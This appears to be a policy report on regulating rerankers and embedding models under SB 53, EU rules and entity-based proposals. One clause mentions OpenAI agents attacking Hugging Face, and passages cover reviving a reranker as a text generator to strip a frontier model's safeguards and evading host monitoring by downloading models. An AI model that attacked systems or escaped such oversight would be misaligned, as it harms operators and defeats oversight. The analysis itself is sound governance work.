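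Counting the teacher's compute is even harder when the teacher belongs to someone else. Text from a language model carries no reliable label, and people copy and mix collections of it. A developer might not know which models wrote its training data, or how much compute went into them. A student can also become a teacher, so a regulator might have to trace several generations of models. Capability tests handle distillation better than a longer compute calculation because they measure the student directly and require no tracing.

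### Why the evidence doesn't carry over to search models

Distillation improves search models. EmbeddingGemma 2, which learned partly from a stronger embedding model, nearly matched a far larger one on code search. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model finds documents.

But the student in that case learned only to reproduce its teacher's vectors, which contain no examples of writing programs or planning a project. A small language model trained on a chatbot's answers can pick up some of the chatbot's general ability, because the answers cover many kinds of task.

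Extra computation per answer doesn't help embedding models and rerankers in the same way it helps language models. An embedding model returns the same vector for a given text every time, and an ordinary reranker returns the same score for the same input. Neither writes out intermediate steps, so neither can reason for longer about a hard case. A system can rerank more documents or search again, but the language model that controls it has to decide what to look for.

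The progress of small general models is a good reason to stop exempting models merely because they are small, but it doesn't justify including rerankers. Rerankers fall outside the general-capability frontier because they can do only one thing, and that would be true even of a reranker with a hundred billion parameters.

Many search models began as language models and may still have their old abilities in their weights, which weakens this argument. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research by Jain and colleagues, who studied simple, precisely defined tasks and found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". If that also holds for search models, a reranker could be a general model with most of its abilities suppressed.

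### Turning a search model back into a text generator

How hard this would be depends on what the developer changed:

- The Qwen3 reranker still has its original output layer, so someone with the weights could let it generate text without any training. How good the text would be depends on how much damage the fine-tuning did.
- Some rerankers have a new final layer that produces a single score. A developer could attach the original layer from the base language model, if that is public, or train a new one.
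- An embedding model such as EmbeddingGemma 2 interprets each token using the words both before and after it. A text generator has only the earlier words, because it hasn't written the later ones yet. The model would therefore have to relearn how to work with half the context.
- A reranker built on BERT has little to recover, because BERT never wrote text in the ordinary way.

Vec2Text is not an example of such a conversion, because the attacker's own language models do the writing.

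The computing would be cheap. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, one dollar pays for 10^18. For a search model with eight billion parameters, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives these costs:

| Further training on ordinary text | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | $48 |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^21 | $4,800 |
| 15% of the original training | 2.6 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
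| The full original training, 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |

These figures exclude salaries and failed attempts, and they don't measure how much ability each amount of training would restore. The last figure is the most anyone would spend on the conversion, because that much would pay for training a language model of the same size from scratch.

For most search models, downloading the original language model is easier than restoring the reranker's ability to generate text. Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, for example, are free to download. Even a fully restored Qwen3 reranker would be only an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters, far from today's frontier, so releasing it gives the public no general ability that it didn't already have.

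The answer could be different if a company built a reranker from a frontier model whose weights it had never released, then let customers download the reranker. If the reranker kept the original's general abilities, a customer might recover much of a frontier model for a few thousand dollars, without the safeguards that the company applies when it hosts the original. The reranker would be as large as the original, so it wouldn't be a small model, but it could look as harmless as one because it outputs only a single number.

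A company could check for this before releasing the weights. It would train the reranker on ordinary text, running general benchmarks as the amount of training increased, then do the same with an untrained network of the same design. If the reranker reached the same scores with much less training, its general abilities had survived, and the company should treat the weights like those of the original model.

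## Should rules attach to the model, the system, the developer or the host?

A law on frontier AI has to specify who must comply, as well as which models are dangerous enough to cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found that they broadly agree on the main duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, but not on what to govern. The duties for the same small model can therefore depend on who offers it.

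A start-up might train an ordinary reranker with two billion parameters that outputs only a relevance score, and sell access to it. A leading laboratory might train an identical one as a sideline to its chatbot. A cloud company might run the model for customers without having trained it, as Cloudflare does with BAAI's reranker.

| What the rule covers | Start-up that trained it | Leading laboratory that trained it | Cloud company that only runs it |
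|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Systems | Depends on the product it is part of | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
| Developers | Exempt | Covered by company-wide duties | Exempt |
| Hosts | Covered if it runs the model for customers | Covered if it runs the model for customers | Covered |

### Rules for models

A rule that attaches to the model depends only on the model's properties, such as training compute, generality or dangerous abilities. The reranker is therefore exempt whoever sells it, and stays exempt if the laboratory buys the start-up. This consistency is the rule's main attraction.

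In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that models are a poor target for rules because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update them, which leaves no clear boundary between one model and the next. If every small change creates a new model, a search company that retrains its reranker weekly would have to file new paperwork each time. Rules could instead count only large changes, but someone would then have to define "large" for techniques that don't exist yet.

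Counting compute raises similar questions. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a small model. The small model would fall below the compute threshold, although it owes its ability to a model above the threshold.

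A direct test of danger has a different flaw, because a developer that comes under the law only when it finds a dangerous ability in its model has a reason not to look for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a risk that checking models one at a time would miss. A developer might have a powerful agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. An embedding model that searches a restricted collection could take the place of the weaker model.

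### Rules for systems

A rule for systems covers such combinations because it applies to a model together with what it is connected to. Sexton points out that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and the open-source OpenClaw are agentic systems rather than frontier models, and expects model-level rules to miss them.

California's law takes some account of the system around a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software, provided the model materially contributed. The developer of a frontier model therefore can't ignore what happens when customers connect it to a search tool. But the act doesn't apply to an agent built on a model below the compute threshold, however capable the agent is.

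The act also excludes risks from information that a frontier model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion would usually cover a chatbot's answer that repeats a public web page found by a reranker. It might not cover a usable plan that the chatbot put together from fifty scattered papers, because the plan didn't exist anywhere before.

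In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) examine how regulators could cover systems directly. They think most products built on frontier models don't advance the frontier, and that common additions such as standard tools don't affect overall safety. An ordinary reranker in a customer-service chatbot fits that description, even though better retrieval can greatly raise a search agent's scores.

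A few systems are more capable than their base models. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools for reading and debugging code, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Goemans and colleagues want companies that build such systems to do their own testing, because the model's developer can't foresee everything that customers will build. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from sharing the responsibility, but the argument is sound.

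Regulating systems is difficult in practice because the few that matter are hard to find among an enormous number of products. A regulator can fit the companies that train frontier models on a one-page list, but it can't list everyone who has connected a chatbot to a search engine.

Rules based on use have the same problem on a larger scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans or other services. A social network's ranking software helps decide who sees a job advertisement, so a small business might have needed a risk plan just to post one. The bill would often have covered a reranker because of where somebody used it. Such a rule may be a reasonable way to address discrimination, but it has nothing to do with frontier AI.

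### Rules for developers

California combines a test of the model with a test of the company. A "frontier developer" has trained or started training a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The heavier duties and the fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

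One might expect everything such a company makes to be covered, including its reranker. The statute mostly rules this out:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Every frontier developer | Frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Frontier models |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
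| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Let safety staff report catastrophic dangers without punishment | Every frontier developer | All foundation models |

Under the act, how much a developer must do depends on its size, but nearly every duty concerns only its frontier models. Reports of incidents involving its other foundation models are "encouraged, but not required".

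The whistleblower protection is the exception, because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. An employee who assesses such risks could therefore safely report a danger from the company's small chatbot. A reranker probably isn't a foundation model, because the definition requires generality of output, but the employee would still be protected for reporting that the reranker had made one of the company's foundation models dangerous.

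This narrow wording suits rerankers, but it may also exempt models made by Anthropic, the kind of company the legislators had in mind. Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are below the compute line. If so, the duty to publish facts about a new model doesn't apply to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this by applying the rules to the company. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion in the past year, or plans to this year, on AI research towards models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spent $2 billion on rerankers alone would therefore be exempt, and they explicitly leave narrow systems to other rules.

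They compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI company can similarly lose a secret training method to a spy, or let a saboteur into its security team, without any change to the models it sells. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

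Under this approach, a large laboratory's reranker would be covered, but the requirements would be light. The paper suggests, among other things, that the company regularly disclose whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or deploys. For the reranker, the company could state in one line that it had found neither. The same rule would also cover the powerful models that a compute threshold misses.

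The company test can also go wrong. A developer could split its spending among subsidiaries, although courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and SB 53 already adds up affiliates' revenue. Goemans and colleagues warn that supervision can turn into box-ticking and favour established firms. More seriously, dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

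A test based on spending would cover some developers that a revenue test misses. California's heavier duties depend on revenue, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, whatever it trained. Spending is also a better guide to what a company is trying to build, since a supermarket chain can have huge revenue and no AI research.

Lawmakers continue to combine compute and revenue tests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a federal draft last edited on 29 September sets thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. If a company has to meet both, the lower compute threshold would cover more of the large laboratories' models without burdening start-ups.

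### Rules for hosts

A host runs a model on its own servers and may have had no part in training it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a cloud company that only runs someone else's model has no duties under the law, however powerful the model is.

Hosting changes who controls access to a reranker, but not what the reranker can do:

| | Hosted | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
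| Who can log the queries | The host | Whoever runs it |
| Who can cut off a user | The host | Nobody outside |
| Who can alter the weights | The host, or the developer | Anyone with a copy |
| Score for a given query and document | The same | The same, if nobody has altered the weights |

An episode in June 2026 shows how much power a host has. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. A developer that had published its model's weights could not have done this. If Cloudflare stopped running BAAI's reranker, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

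This power makes hosts an attractive target for regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, proposes that governments require "inference providers", meaning services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. It proposes the same duty for developers, users and companies that offer AI products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in spreading these duties, since the proposals followed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a host that leaves its servers open to attack is a danger whoever trained the model.

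Other proposals would have hosts monitor their customers. Ansari reviews the idea that cloud companies could check who their customers are, keep records and enforce rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks are easier to apply to training than to everyday use. A company training a large model rents thousands of chips for months, whereas a hosted model may get millions of short requests from other people's software.

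Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several signals. An automated filter could scan for signs of particular misuse, such as work on pathogens, and the host would keep and inspect the relevant logs only when the filter detected misuse with high confidence. The host could also look for unusual amounts of computation. If both signals appeared and the customer had no legitimate reason for them, a closer look would be justified. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially viable, in large part because of privacy.

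Monitoring a reranker would be intrusive and reveal little. Heavy use is normal, since one search can take a hundred runs of the model. The host receives the text of every candidate document along with the query, so a filter would have to scan customers' contracts, medical notes and emails. It might occasionally flag a worrying search, but the customer could avoid the filter by downloading a free reranker.

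The same escape weakens monitoring of general models, though less so while the best models are available only from a host. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. A host's controls might therefore delay a determined attacker by about half a year, whereas a reranker's host can't cause even that delay. The delay could be valuable if defenders use the time to fix their software.

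A basic security duty still makes sense for hosts that store customers' embeddings, however old the model, because attackers can often recover the texts.

### What counts as offering a model in Europe

The EU puts most duties on the "provider", which develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission says a model reaches the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether as a download or through a cloud service or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to a model). A company can't avoid the rules by keeping the weights on servers in another country and selling only access.

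A company can also place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for customers. For example, a search company that built a general-purpose model and used it only to rank results would still have placed it on the market.

A cloud company that runs BAAI's reranker under BAAI's name doesn't appear to be its provider. It might be a provider if it had another firm build a model and then sold that model as its own. In either case, provider duties apply only if the model is general-purpose, and an ordinary reranker isn't. API access only determines whether a company has offered the model.

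Hosting does affect one exemption. Developers of open-source models can skip some documentation, but only if they publish the weights and don't charge for the model. A company that sells access and keeps its weights secret can't use the exemption, however small the model is.

### A travel company with a customer-service model

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say who the developer is. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Curl argues that if Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, because SB 53 counts the original training together with the fine-tuning. Airbnb's revenue is above $500 million, so it would also have the heavier duties. A Georgetown professor quoted by CIO Dive also thought that businesses fine-tuning large models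 in-house might have direct obligations.

The statute's wording makes this less likely than Curl suggests, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Curl's reading is possible, since the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, but it gives little weight to that requirement.

The example also works only if the base model is larger than the Qwen models whose training compute is easiest to estimate. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fourteenth of California's threshold, so Airbnb could fine-tune it without creating a frontier model under any reading of the law. Curl is right, though, that a company may not know how much compute a base model took if the original developer keeps the figure secret.

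EU guidelines deal with this case more clearly. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the base model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the travel company uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it:

| Rule | Compute that counts (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Does the company become responsible? |
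|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Curl's reading | 3.0001 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, counting only the company's own compute | 10^22 | 10^26 | No |
| EU guidelines | 10^22 | 10^26, a third of the original | No |

The company would have to do 10,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the EU threshold. At the rough price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, it would spend $100 million instead of $10,000. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

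The rule also settles most cases in which a start-up makes a reranker from a downloaded model. A third of the compute behind Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter model is about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's first round of further training for its embedding model took roughly an eightieth of that amount, so a start-up that did the same work wouldn't become a provider.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the one-third threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original compute is unknown, the company can use a third of the EU's general thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the travel company's case, the limit would fall by a factor of thirty because the original developer had kept the compute figure secret.

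The one-third figure is probably too high for the most powerful models. An outside company that achieved a jump like the one behind OpenAI's o1 would probably be well under the limit. Regulators would then have to rely on the broader test of capability, which is harder to apply.

As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count a model's cumulative compute but treat a company as a frontier developer only if AI development is a substantial part of its business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but exempt Airbnb. Curl also wants to stop specialised AI companies such as Cursor and Harvey from escaping the law by building on other developers' models.

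The state's Department of Technology can only recommend such a change to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and under the statute it should prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can check. The phrase "a substantial AI development business" meets neither criterion. A spending threshold would serve the same purpose, and an auditor could verify whether a company met it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

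### The cost of covering too much or too little

People who favour narrow rules worry about overloading regulators as well as about companies' costs. SB 53 already requires large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months by default. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that routine filings, sent even when nothing has changed, could make important information harder to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that governments have few people with the expertise to read the filings.

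Suppose an agency has 3,000 hours a year to review models. With 15 frontier models, it can spend 200 hours on each. If the law also covered 585 search models, the average would fall to five hours. The agency could spend less time on the search models, but it would first have to identify them.

Supporters of wider rules can point to dangerous or highly capable models that a narrow law misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves note that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, although it beat many frontier models at programming. *Trust but Verify* reports that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. A law that misses models with these abilities fails at its main purpose, even if it requires paperwork for the models it does cover.

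The two errors can be put on one scale. Covering a type of model is worth the cost if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that a model of that type would contribute to a catastrophe, r is the share of those catastrophes that the rule would prevent, L is the loss and c is the cost of compliance per model. Take a loss of $1 billion, the property damage at which SB 53 starts to call a risk catastrophic. If full testing costs $1 million and prevents a tenth of the catastrophes, it is worthwhile when p is above 1 in 100. If a short declaration costs $10,000 and prevents one in a hundred, it is worthwhile above 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a law can reasonably ask a little of many companies and a lot of a few.

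For an ordinary reranker, r is close to zero because an attacker can switch to another one. Restricting it therefore prevents almost nothing, however bad the catastrophe would be, even though the formula seems to justify covering almost anything when L is as large as $1 trillion and p is tiny. A new general-purpose model just below the compute line is different, because it may have abilities that no free model offers yet.

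Regulators should probably choose which companies to cover by their spending on general AI research, and hold them responsible for all their general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. The companies could use a single declaration to list rerankers and embedding models that can't generate text, with no further testing. This exemption shouldn't cover a reranker built from an unreleased frontier model if the company plans to publish the reranker's weights, because a customer might be able to turn it back into a text generator.
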